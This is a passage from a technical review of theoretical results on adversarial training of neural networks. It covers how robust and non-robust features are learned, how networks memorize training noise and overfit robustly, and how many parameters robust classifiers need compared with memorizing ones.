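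Under the growth rule, the change happens at about the same time. Without noise and with typical starting weights, the attack removes roughly a third of the non-robust signal after 100 steps and about 60% after 200. By step 200, the non-robust feature is growing at less than a tenth of its unattacked rate and $B$ is still below 0.1, whereas standard training takes $B$ past 0.5 in about 100 steps. The scores at this stage are tiny, around 0.005 for the true class, but clean accuracy can still be perfect because it depends only on which class has the higher score.

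The rise in robust accuracy is weaker evidence. An attacker with a radius of 1.2 can make the two classes coincide, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about one half on these data. Li and Li measured it with PGD, so any value above that limit in their curve would mean that PGD missed successful attacks. Their measurements of how much of each feature the filters contain do not have this problem.

### From one weak attack to every attack

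The proof shows in two steps that training against a single gradient step can protect a network against every perturbation within the radius. It first shows that, at the end of training, the filters contain a lot of the robust feature and very little of anything else. It then bounds the effect of the worst perturbation on filters of that kind, without referring to the training attack. The training attack therefore only has to be strong enough to stop the non-robust feature from growing.

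This argument works only if the filters contain nothing else that an attacker could use. The gradient step also moves a patch in directions other than its own feature, which the appendix lists. In a non-robust patch, the attack subtracts some of the robust vector. It also moves the patch along other classes' feature vectors and against what is left of the filters' random starting weights. Li and Li argue that the other classes' features are harmless because a filter's amounts of them never grow beyond the order of their starting size. They carry this over from standard training, where updates can only shrink these amounts when they are positive, and say the proof is similar.

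They give no such bound for the starting weights, which are the more serious problem. A filter starts with $d$ random numbers of typical size $1/\sqrt d$, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change all $d$ input coordinates at once. Moving every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the filter's response by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt d$, while the robust signal contributes about $\alpha\log d$. With $d = 10{,}000$, the response drops by about $80\epsilon$ and the signal contributes about $9\alpha$. For any fixed ratio of $\alpha$ to $\epsilon$, the drop exceeds the signal's contribution once $d is large enough. An attacker could also move each coordinate in the direction of its weight's sign to raise the score of a wrong class.

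So the third property in Theorem 4.4 holds only if training shrinks the starting weights greatly. It may, because the training attack pushes patches against these weights, and a filter that learns from such a patch loses a little of them. The appendix gives an equation for this process but does not solve it. In the version with sample noise, the appendix expresses the filter at every time as its full starting weights plus what it has learned. The bound in the lemma for the claimed robustness to every perturbation then omits the starting weights. It also omits the attacker's option of adding another class's robust vector to every patch, which already caused trouble for the hand-built robust solution.

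The gap is much smaller for an $\ell_2$ attack. A filter's starting weights have length about 1, so an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change their contribution to the filter's response by only about $\epsilon$. Li and Li say that their results extend easily to other norms, and on this point the $\ell_2$ version looks safer than the $\ell_\infty$ version they prove.

### What the phases depend on

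The first phase occurs because the weights start small and the attack's step is proportional to the gradient. PGD takes steps of a fixed size, so it would reach the full radius from the first training step. If we consider only the feature directions, the last row of the table would then apply from the start, and the non-robust feature would never take the lead. PGD would also move every other coordinate by a fixed amount, so the starting weights would matter from the beginning. Li and Li leave multi-step attacks to future work.

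The proof also assumes that every feature lies along one coordinate axis, so robust and non-robust features differ only in strength. Suppose instead that a feature of length one were spread evenly over 100 coordinates, with 0.1 in each. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius 0.12 could then change its amount by 1.2, ten times as much as for a feature on one axis. A strong feature that covers many pixels could therefore be fragile, while a weaker one concentrated in a few pixels could be robust.

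The noise lemma for adversarial training, which shows that the filters do not fit the noise in individual examples, also refers back to the standard-training proof. The lemma is important because Li and Li's 2025 paper proves that adversarial training can instead memorize its training points.

### Purification instead of replacement

In an earlier proof by Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training changes the network much less. In *Feature Purification*, each input is a combination of a few out of $d$ possible directions plus noise, and no direction is non-robust in itself. With $k$ directions active in a typical input, standard training produces filters that point mostly along one direction but also contain a small amount of every other, of order $k/d$ each. This "dense mixture" hardly responds to clean inputs, so standard training does not remove it, but a small perturbation along it can change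 the predicted label. Adversarial training removes the mixture, which changes the squared length of the weights by a vanishing fraction. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones, whereas in Theorem 4.4 the robust feature overtakes the non-robust one. The results differ partly because the data differ and partly because Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from a network that has already finished standard training. Both papers prove that training with a one-step attack makes the network robust to every perturbation within the radius, and Allen-Zhu and Li's main theorem proves this for an $\ell_2$ attack.

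### Starting with standard training

If early adversarial training behaves like standard training, then replacing its first part with standard training should cost little. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, tested this recipe on deep networks. With 20 standard epochs followed by 80 adversarial ones on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 70.2% for 100 adversarial epochs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, was 36.2% for both. The recipe also saved about 17% of the training time, because an adversarial epoch took 124 seconds and a standard one 19. They then varied the length of the standard stage within the same 100 epochs:

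| Standard epochs | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 40.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 35.1 |

Up to 30 epochs of standard training made almost no difference to robustness, which fits the first phase. The growth rule may explain the decline after that. A long standard stage takes $B$ far past the level at which the attack would have stopped its growth, and the rule has no term that reduces it. In the simulated setting, this would happen after about 80 of the 1,000 steps. The networks would then withstand the training attack but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adds another class's non-robust vector.

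But in these runs a longer standard stage also meant fewer adversarial epochs, which could equally explain the decline. The experiments in *Feature Purification* suggest that having fewer adversarial epochs was the cause, since adversarial training that started from a fully standard-trained network did no worse than adversarial training from random weights.

The speed of the improvement is harder to reconcile with the two phases. In the convolutional networks of Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy rose steeply within about five epochs of the switch to adversarial training. In the patch model, the robust feature is still close to its starting size when standard training ends. In the running example, it is about 0.05 after 100 steps, and under a full-strength attack it would need roughly 1,400 more steps to reach 0.5. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not the features in the filters,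 so other explanations are possible. Theirs is that standard training builds general features that adversarial training can then adapt. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem also predicts a quick rise, because in their setting the filters already contain most of what robust classification requires. Their adversarial stage takes about $d^{0.72}/\eta$ steps, compared with $d^{1.01}/\eta$ for the standard stage before it.

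## How adversarial training can memorize its training points

Li and Li (first posted in 2023, presented at ICML 2025) proved that adversarial training can fail to fully learn the robust feature. On patch data with a single class signal, their adversarially trained network only partly learns the signal and fits each training example using that example's own noise. The resulting network is accurate on clean inputs but not robust on new ones, a combination they call clean generalization and robust overfitting (CGRO).

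### One signal and an attack that nearly erases it

The data follow the patch model without the non-robust feature. The signal patch contains $\alpha y\,u$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is the signal vector, and the other patches contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to $u$. The signal strength $\alpha$ exceeds the length of a noise vector, about $\sigma_n\sqrt d$, by some power of $d$.

Li and Li set the perturbation radius just below the signal strength, at

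$$\epsilon=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt d\;\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\Big),$$

where polylog means some power of the logarithm. Ignoring logarithms, an attack on the signal patch can remove all but a fraction $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal. With $d=100$, a tenth is left. The signal is therefore only just a robust feature, whereas in the 2024 theorems it was far stronger than the radius.

The network is the two-layer convolutional one with its filters tied in pairs of opposite sign. For an odd power $q$, and up to a constant factor, its score becomes

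$$f(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\langle w_r,x_p\rangle^q .$$

The network predicts the sign of $f$. The margin $y f(X)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss $L=\log(1+e^{-yf(X)})$ falls as the margin grows. Training minimizes a mixture of clean and attacked loss,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,L(X_i,y_i)+\lambda\,L(\tilde X_i,y_i)\Big],$$

where $\tilde X_i$ is the attacked version of example $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the attacked part. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, but the theorem requires $\lambda<1$.

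The training attack finds the exact worst perturbation of the signal patch along $u$ and leaves the noise patches unchanged.

### Theorem 5.9

Two quantities describe what the filters have learned. Let $A_r=\langle w_r,u\rangle$ be the amount of signal in filter $r$. The true-feature quantity is

$$U=\sum_{r} A_r^{\,q},$$

and the noise quantity of training example $i$ is

$$V_i=\sum_{r}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{noise patches}}\big(y_i\langle w_r,\xi_{i,p}\rangle\big)^q ,$$

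where $\xi_{i,p}$ is the noise in patch $p$ of that example. $V_i$ is large when the filters respond to this particular noise in a way that favours the correct label. The margin on example $i$ is $\alpha^qU+V_i$ on the clean input and $(\alpha-\epsilon)^qU+V_i$ under the training attack.

Theorem 5.9 covers a polynomially long run of gradient descent, with a number of filters proportional to the number of training examples $N$. With high probability, the trained network satisfies

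1. $U=\Theta(\alpha^{-q})$, so it has learned part of the signal;
2. $V_i=\Theta(1)$ for every training example, so it has memorized the noise of each one.

($\Theta$ means "of this order".) Therefore, the clean test error and the robust training error both tend to zero, while the robust test error is at least $\tfrac12-o(1)$, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $d$ grows.

### Where the margins come from

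By the first item, $\alpha^qU$ is of order 1. This is enough to classify a clean input, but the attack multiplies it by $(1-\epsilon/\alpha)^q$. With $d=100$ and $q=3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, the multiplier is $0.1^3=0.001$. On a training example, the memorized noise adds a margin of order 1 that the attack cannot change.

A new example has fresh noise. A filter that responds with 1 to a memorized noise vector responds with about $1/\sqrt d=0.1$ to a fresh one, and cubing reduces that to about 0.001. If 20 memorized examples each have their own filter, their contributions have random signs and add up to about 0.02 in size. The total is larger if several examples share a filter. Taking each term of order 1 to be exactly 1 gives the following margins.

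| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Training example, attacked | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |
| New example, clean | 1 | about ±0.02 | about 1 |
| New example, attacked | 0.001 | about ±0.02 | nearly random sign |

The last row shows why the value in the theorem is one half. Once the attack has shrunk the signal, the fresh noise determines the prediction, and the sign of that noise is unrelated to the label. The proof of this bound uses only the signal-patch attack, so a stronger attacker can only raise the robust test error.

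The network's filters therefore point partly along the robust feature $u$, and this component gives the network its clean accuracy. In the theorem on standard training, the robust feature hardly grew at all. Here it grows until the network classifies the clean inputs correctly, then stops well short of what robustness would need. For the signal alone to give a margin of 1 under attack, the filter's component along $u$ would have to be about $\sqrt d$ times larger, or ten times larger with $d=100$.

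### The three stages

**The signal grows.** Let $A$ be the largest amount of signal in any filter, and let $\psi(z)=1/(1+e^z)$, which is one half at zero margin and falls towards zero as the margin grows. Lemma 5.11 gives a lower bound on the growth per step:

$$A\;\leftarrow\;A+\Theta(\eta\,\alpha^q)\,A^{q-1}\,\psi(\alpha^qU),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the growth rule from the two-feature data, with $\psi$ in the place of $1-p_i$. For $q=3$ and starting weights of size $\sigma_0$, the amount reaches order $1/\alpha$ after about

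$$T_0\approx\frac{1}{\eta\,\alpha^3\sigma_0}$$

steps. The clean margin is then of order 1, and the clean part of the loss has little left to gain.

**The growth of the signal stalls.** The attacked part of the loss is still high. The attacked margin is about 0.001, which leaves the loss near its starting value of $\log 2\approx0.69$. One might expect this to drive the signal up further, but the attacked signal patch is weak, and its strength enters the growth rule $q$ times. Lemma 5.12 bounds the signal after time $T_0$ by

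$$A^{(t)}\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{\eta(\alpha-\epsilon)^q}{N}\Big)\sum_{s=T_0}^{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi\big((\alpha-\epsilon)^qU^{(s)}+V_i^{(s)}\big)+\tilde O(\alpha^{-1}),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms. The last term is the amount the filter already had. The first term is the further growth, and its factor $(\alpha-\epsilon)^q$ is a thousand times smaller than the $\alpha^q$ of the first stage when $d=100$ and $q=3$. The sum also stops increasing once the $V_i$ are large, because $\psi$ is then small.

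**The noise takes over.** Write $v_{i,p}$ for the largest response $y_i\langle w_r,\xi_{i,p}\rangle$ of any filter to one noise patch. Lemma 5.13 states that

$$v_{i,p}^{(t)}\ge v_{i,p}^{(0)}+\Theta\Big(\frac{\eta\,\sigma_n^2d}{N}\Big)\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\psi\big(V_i^{(s)}\big)\big(v_{i,p}^{(s)}\big)^{q-1}-\tilde O\Big(\frac{P\sigma_n^2\sqrt d}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The response to a training example's noise feeds its own growth, just as the signal did. The subtracted term comes from the other noise vectors, which are almost but not exactly at right angles to this one. The noise responses have been growing since the first step, only more slowly than the signal, and the attacked loss keeps them growing after the signal has stalled. For $q=3$ they reach order 1 after about

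$$T_1\approx\frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_n^3\,d^{3/2}}$$

steps. From then on, the training loss falls roughly like $1/(\eta(t-T_1))$, and the network has fitted its attacked training set.

### How much longer memorization takes

Dividing the two times gives

$$\frac{T_1}{T_0}\approx N\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_n\sqrt d}\Big)^3 .$$

The factor $N$ appears because each noise vector has a $1/N$ share in the average gradient. The other factor is the cube of the signal-to-noise ratio, where the ratio is the signal strength divided by the length of a noise vector.

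Li and Li ran a simulation with $\alpha=10$, $\sigma_n=1$, $d=100$, $N=20$ and $q=3$. A noise vector there has length about 10, the same as the signal, so memorizing the noise takes about $20\times1^3=20$ times as long as learning the signal. With their learning rate of 0.1 and $\sigma_0=0.01$, the formulas give about 1 step for the signal and 20 for the noise. Doubling the number of training examples doubles the time for the noise and doesn't change the time for the signal.

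*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had already found that this quantity governs standard training. Each input has one signal patch and one noise patch. If $N$ times the $q$-th power of the signal-to-noise ratio is large enough, the network learns the signal, its responses to the noise stay at about their starting size, and its test loss is small. If the signal is too weak, the network memorizes the noise and its test loss stays above a constant. Once standard training has learned the signal, the loss is too low to drive further learning of the noise. In Li and Li's setting, the same quantity is large and the network also learns the signal first, but it then memorizes the noise because the attack keeps the loss high.

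### The weight of the clean loss

The formulas for $T_0$ and $T_1$ leave out a factor that matters in the simulation. As long as the attack removes nearly all of the signal, the network learns the signal only from the clean part of the loss, which has weight $1-\lambda$. The noise is the same in clean and attacked inputs, so $\lambda$ does not slow noise learning. The simulation uses $\lambda=0.9$, which makes signal learning ten times slower and lowers the ratio from 20 to 2. With the constants from the proof restored and typical starting weights, the signal takes about 4 steps to learn and the noise about 7.

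With $\lambda=1$ the order reverses. At a radius of 9, the theorem's radius for $\alpha=10$ and $d=100$ ignoring logarithms, the signal would grow a thousand times more slowly than on clean inputs. The network would fit its training points using their noise long before it learned the signal, and its clean test accuracy should be little better than guessing.

The clean generalization in Theorem 5.9 thus depends on the clean examples in the loss, at least for numbers like these. Li and Li describe their loss as a general form that includes the method of Mądry and colleagues, but that method trains only on attacked inputs and still gives networks with good clean accuracy in practice. So clean generalization on photographs must have some other source as well. Perhaps a typical attack leaves much more than a tenth of the useful signal.

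### More examples, or more of the signal left

The dependence on $N$ also affects whether the network memorizes at all. After the first stage, the signal keeps growing slowly from the attacked patches. With $\alpha=10$ and a radius of 9, the attacked signal has strength 1, and $A$ would need to rise from about 0.1 to 1 for a robust margin, which takes about 70 steps. The noise needs about 7 steps when $N=20$, but about 70 when $N=200$. With several hundred examples, the signal could become robust first, and the attacked loss would drop before the network had memorized much.

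Li and Li's assumptions require only that $N$ be polynomial in $d$, but their proof also uses an upper bound on the learning rate times the number of steps. Training must last at least $T_1$ steps, and $T_1$ grows with $N$, so this bound also limits $N$. The limit is consistent with Rice and colleagues' finding that additional unlabelled images reduced robust error, although that experiment did not measure memorization.

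The radius matters in a similar way. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer, a network that weighs patches against one another, on almost the same data. They let the training attack change every patch. For a moderate radius and a strong enough signal, they proved that the robust test error is at most

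$$\exp\Big(-C\,d\;\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\big)^2\Big),$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and $C$ is a constant. At the radius in Theorem 5.9, the last factor is about $1/d$, which cancels the $d$ in front. The bound then depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio and no longer improves with dimension, so the guarantee is weakest where Li and Li prove memorization.

A few difficult examples can have the same effect as a large radius. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* uses nearly the same data, a cubic activation and the same signal-only attack. Most examples carry a signal the network can learn, but a few carry a second signal that its filters cannot represent. The times for learning the signal and for memorizing noise match Li and Li's up to logarithms. If every example has the learnable signal, the noise responses stay at their starting size and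 the robust test error tends to zero. If even a handful carry the second signal, the network memorizes the noise of at least one of them, and the robust test error is at least about one half, even though every test example has the learnable signal.

In both proofs, some training examples keep a high loss that the learned signal cannot reduce, and apart from the signal, only their noise distinguishes them. In Li and Li's data, this applies to every example because the attack removes most of the signal from all of them.

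### The simulation

Each simulated input has a signal patch and a noise patch. Li and Li trained ten filters for 100 steps on 20 examples and measured robust accuracy with PGD.

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 98.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 17.5% |

They also tracked the quantities in the theorem during training. $U$ rose first and levelled off, and then the noise quantities rose for all training examples, which matches the order of the three lemmas.

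The simulation uses a radius of 10, which equals the signal strength, whereas the theorem keeps the radius slightly below it. An attacker can therefore erase the signal in every example, so no classifier could exceed about 50% robust test accuracy, as in the 2024 simulation. At least half of the test failures would have occurred even if the network had learned the signal perfectly. An attack confined to the signal patch would have left accuracy close to 50%, because the outcome would depend on fresh noise. The measured accuracy of 17.5% indicates that PGD also changed the noise patch and exploited what the filters had absorbed from the training noise. The growth of the noise quantities is more direct evidence of memorization than the test accuracy.

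### What the restricted attack leaves out

Theorem 5.9 derives its low robust training error from the training loss, so it covers only attacks that move the signal patch along $u$. The theorem assumes that the signal is much longer than a noise vector, and the radius is almost as large as the signal. An attacker who may use the whole radius on any patch can therefore replace a memorized noise vector with a negative multiple of itself.

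Suppose $\alpha=30$, the noise vectors have length 10, and the radius is 27. Changing $\xi$ to $-1.7\,\xi$ uses the whole radius. Since the score cubes each response, the noise contribution goes from 1 to $-4.9$. The signal still contributes 1, so the network misclassifies its own training example. In the actual simulation, the signal and the noise have equal length, so an attacker can cancel the noise but cannot reverse it. This may be why PGD found no successful attack on the training set.

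Networks trained on photographs do better than this. Li and Li's wide CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on nearly all of its training images, even though PGD can change every pixel. Whatever the network memorized is therefore harder to attack than the noise in the theorem.

The restriction also affects what the network learns. The noise vectors in Theorem 5.9 are shorter than the radius, so an attack allowed to change them could remove them, as the attack on the two-feature data removed the non-robust signal. The growth rule suggests that memorization would then stall. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* adopts the restriction on the grounds that a failure in such an idealized setting must have a deeper cause. That argument is reasonable when a restriction only makes the network's task easier, but this one also makes memorization worthwhile by preventing the attack from removing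 the noise.

The network fails to learn filters that contain only $u$, but such filters would have the same weakness as the hand-built robust filters of the 2024 paper. With $\alpha=10$ and a radius of 9, an attacker can subtract about 6.4 from the signal and add 6.4 units of the opposite signal to a noise patch. The true class's score is then proportional to $3.6^3\approx47$, and the wrong class's to $6.4^3\approx262$. The comparison between memorizing the training points and learning $u$ is therefore clear only for attacks on the signal patch.

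### Memorizing locally

In Li and Li's proof, the noise in a training example identifies that example. When an input contains that noise, the network's filters add a margin of order 1 for the right label, whatever the attacker has done to the signal patch. This protects the network only against perturbations of that one training point. A relatively small network can do this, whereas a classifier that is robust everywhere may have to be far larger.

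Li and Li looked for the same pattern in networks trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with a training radius of 0.1, and on CIFAR-10 images, with a radius of 8/255. They measured the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the largest rise in the loss, within various radii of each training image. Both stayed small up to the training radius and increased sharply beyond it. During training, the gradients within the training radius shrank around the training images of both data sets but grew around the CIFAR-10 test images.

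These measurements support the claim that the protection is tied to individual training points, at least on CIFAR-10. They do not show what the network uses to recognise those points. It could be something like sample noise, or an unusual object or background found in only one image.

The paper's appendix turns the observation into a bound. With high probability, the robust test loss exceeds the robust training loss by at most a constant times

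$$N^{-1/(D+2)}\;\mathbb E_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big\|\nabla_X L(f(X+\delta),y)\big\|_{q'}\Big],$$

where $D$ is the number of input coordinates, $1/p+1/q'=1$, and the expectation is over new examples. If the loss is flat around new inputs as well as training inputs, robust overfitting must be small. On CIFAR-10, Li and Li found that the average gradient around new inputs grew much faster during training than the one around training inputs, and that the gap in robust loss widened with it.

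The factor in front barely changes the bound. For CIFAR-10, where $D=3{,}072$ and $N=50{,}000$, it is about 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3074}$ times as many images. The bound therefore gives no useful estimate of how much more data would help, although the simulated example suggests that using a few hundred training points instead of 20 could prevent memorization.

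## Why a robust classifier may need a far larger network than a memorizing one

For some data, making a network robust only near its training points takes far fewer parameters than making it robust everywhere. Li and Li prove this in the other half of their 2025 paper, which sets gradient descent aside and counts the parameters a network needs to represent each kind of classifier. This result gives a second explanation of CGRO, which is that a network of practical size may be large enough to represent the memorizing classifier but not the robust one.

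### The assumptions

Each input has $D$ coordinates and belongs to class $+1$ or $-1$. Li and Li assume that every coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$ for some constant $R$, and that inputs of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, so some function classifies them robustly. They also assume that some ReLU network $f_{\text{clean}}$, whose units output $\max(z,0)$, has a number of parameters polynomial in $D$, a clean error that tends to zero and a robust error above some constant.

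This last assumption presupposes that an accurate network can be fragile, which the theorem on standard training proved. The argument concerns how much larger such a network must be to become robust, whatever made it fragile.

### Overwriting a fragile classifier near its training points

The repair in Lemma 4.5 keeps the clean classifier everywhere except in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each training example $X_i$, where it writes in the right label $y_i$:

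$$f_S(X)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if }\|X-X_i\|\le\epsilon\text{ for some training example } i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(X) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robust training error is zero, because an attack on a training example cannot leave its ball and balls of different classes do not overlap. The clean error is no higher than that of $f_{\text{clean}}$, because a new input inside a ball is within $\epsilon$ of a training example and must have the same class, so it gets the right label.

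The robust test error stays high because most attacks on new inputs end outside all the balls, where $f_S$ is still the fragile classifier. An attacked input can end inside a ball of its own class only if the original input was within $2\epsilon$ of a training example, so the repair lowers the robust error by at most the share of new inputs that are this close. Li and Li do not state that this share must be small, but the lemma needs it. If the data consisted of only a few hundred distinct inputs, the balls would soon cover all of them and $f_S$ would be robust.

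The share is tiny in the following example. The first $D-1$ coordinates of an input are each 0 or 1 at random, so they pick out a corner of a cube. The last coordinate is 0.51 or 0.49, fixed for each corner by a single coin toss, and the label is $+1$ if it is 0.51. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. Different corners are a distance of 1 apart, so the classes are well separated. A classifier that checks whether the last coordinate exceeds 0.5 is always right on clean inputs and always wrong under attack. With $D=20$ the cube has 524,288 corners, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1,000 of them. After the repair, the classifier withstands every attack on its training examples, but attacks still fool it on at least 99.8% of new inputs.

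### The cost in parameters

To turn $f_S$ into a network, Li and Li rewrite it as a sum:

$$f_S(X)=f_{\text{clean}}(X)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(X)\big)\,\mathbb 1\{\|X-X_i\|\le\epsilon\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. Each term needs three pieces:

1. For an $\ell_2$ ball, the network computes the squared distance from $X$ to $X_i$, which is a sum of $D$ squares. A ReLU network cannot square a number exactly, but a construction that Dmitry Yarotsky published in 2017 does it to any error $e$ with about $\log(1/e)$ parameters. One distance therefore costs about $D$ parameters, up to logarithms.
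2. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the ball. Two ReLU units give a ramp instead. With $t$ for the squared distance, $1-\max\big(\tfrac{t-a}{b-a},0\big)+\max\big(\tfrac{t-b}{b-a},0\big)$ equals 1 up to $a$, falls in a straight line and stays at 0 from $b$ on. The ramp has to end before it reaches the ball of an example from the other class, which is possible because the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart.
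3. A small network, also from Yarotsky's paper, approximates the product of the ramp and $y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(X)$.

In Theorem 4.4, summing this over the $N$ training examples gives a network with $\mathrm{poly}(D)+\tilde O(ND)$ parameters, where the $\mathrm{poly}(D)$ parameters are for the clean classifier. For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is about 154 million.

The sum has a small flaw because balls of the same class can overlap. Li and Li say that the balls never overlap, but their assumption separates only examples of different classes. Where two balls overlap, the sum applies the correction twice, which can reverse the label if $f_{\text{clean}}$ has a large output there. Capping that output between $-1$ and $1$ removes the problem.

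### Memorizing with narrower networks

The distance computation has to carry all $D$ coordinates through the network. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, avoid this by compressing the input first. They want a network that gives the right label throughout a ball around every training point, with no demands on other inputs. Their first layer projects the input to $k$ dimensions, and the rest of the network adds up ball indicators as before. The projection must keep balls of different classes apart. The usual guarantee for random projections (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma) is not enough for this, because it preserves the distances between the points themselves but allows the projection to stretch their surroundings until they overlap. Egosi and colleagues prove a stronger version. If $\Delta$ is the smallest $\ell_2$ distance between training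 examples of different classes, a suitable projection exists whenever

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}\;\le\;\frac{0.076}{\sqrt D}\,N^{-2/(k-6)} .$$

A width $k$ proportional to $\log N$ keeps the last factor constant, so the radius need not shrink as the training set grows. The number of parameters falls from about $ND$ to about $N$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the first layer's weights. Egosi and colleagues also prove that a network narrower than $D$ fails on some data set if $\epsilon/\Delta$ exceeds $2416\,N^{-2/k}$, so logarithmic width is necessary as well as sufficient.

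The reduction in network size comes with a much smaller radius. For a data set the size of CIFAR-10, a width of 28 is enough, but only for a radius of about 0.05% of the distance between the classes, although any radius below 50% is possible in principle. At this size, the necessary condition rules out only widths of 1 and 2. The same projection could probably make Li and Li's repaired classifier smaller. A random projection that keeps the training points apart should also keep most new inputs out of balls of the wrong class, but neither paper proves this.

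Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, traced how the number of parameters needed for robust memorization depends on the radius $\epsilon$. They measure the radius as a share $\rho=2\epsilon/\Delta$ of half the class distance $\Delta$, so $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Fitting $N$ points without robustness takes about $\sqrt N$ parameters, and robust memorization takes no more than this if $\rho$ is below $1/(5N\sqrt D)$. For larger $\rho$, it takes more.

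In a simple example, the origin has one label and the $D$ unit vectors along the coordinate axes have the other, so $\Delta=1$ and each ball has radius $\rho/2$. If the first layer has only $m$ units, the network's output depends on the input only through a projection to $m$ dimensions. The squared lengths of the $D$ projected unit vectors add up to at most $m$, so at least one of them has length at most $\sqrt{m/D}$. If $\rho>\sqrt{m/D}$, the ball around that vector overlaps the ball around the origin after the projection. A robust classifier therefore needs at least $\rho^2D$ units in its first layer, each with $D$ weights.

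The table gives the bounds of Kim and colleagues for $N=50{,}000$ and $D=3{,}072$, without constants and logarithms.

| $\rho$ | Some data sets need at least | Enough for every data set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |
| close to 1 | 9.4 million | 470 billion |

The last figure is $ND^2$, far above Li and Li's $ND$, mainly because Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros, whereas the count for Yarotsky's construction includes only the connections in use. Still, none of these figures is exponential in $D$.

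### Why robustness everywhere can cost exponentially more

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that, for some well-separated data, a ReLU network has a constant gap between robust training and test error unless its size is exponential in the input dimension.

Suppose a classifier is robust at a corner of the cube. An attacker can move the last coordinate to exactly 0.5 whether it started at 0.49 or 0.51, so the classifier must give the label assigned to that corner by coin toss even when the coordinate is 0.5. A classifier that is robust at every corner is in effect a table of all the coin tosses, and with $n=2^{D-1}$ corners there are $2^n$ possible tables.

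Suppose that for every possible table, some network with $M$ parameters is robust on 99% of the corners. Networks of this size can then produce every labelling of the $n$ points with at most 1% errors. The VC dimension of a class of networks is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, and it limits how many labellings the class can produce on a larger set. Li and Li's counting argument therefore gives a VC dimension of at least about $0.28n$. But the VC dimension of ReLU networks with $M$ parameters is at most of order $M^2$. Leaving out constants, $M$ must be at least about 400 for $D=20$ and $4\times10^{14}$ for $D=100$. If $M$ is smaller, then for at least one table no network of that size is robust on 99% of the corners, and the distribution built from this table is the hard one.

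Theorem 4.7 extends this from a clean classifier with one flat boundary to any clean classifier that is a ReLU network of polynomial size. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, so its boundary consists of flat pieces. Li and Li choose one piece, spread exponentially many points over it at least $2\epsilon$ apart, and shift each point slightly to one side or the other. They assert without proof that some piece is large enough to hold so many points. The theorem doesn't depend on this step, because it states only that a hard distribution meeting the assumptions exists, and the cube with its flat boundary is already an example.

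### Network size in practice

To test the theory, Li and Li adversarially trained networks of several sizes with PGD. On MNIST, they used a radius of 0.3 and a small LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network, with every layer widened by a factor of up to 16. On CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 8/255 and a WideResNet-34, a much deeper network, with width factors from 1 to 10. The last column is the difference between robust training and robust test accuracy.

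| Data set | Width factor | Clean test (%) | Robust test (%) | Robust training (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 4 and 8 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.70 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | 12 | 95.06 | 77.96 | 99.30 | 21.3 |
| MNIST | 16 | 94.85 | 83.43 | 99.50 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.56 | 43.39 | 64.19 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84.92 | 43.74 | 79.82 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 85.83 | 46.25 | 97.37 | 51.1 |
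| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.05 | 50.08 | 99.57 | 49.5 |

In the CIFAR-10 results, which fit the theory best, robust memorization became easy at much smaller widths than robust generalization did. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widest network has about a hundred times as many as the narrowest. This increase raised robust accuracy by 35 points on the training images but by only 7 on new ones.

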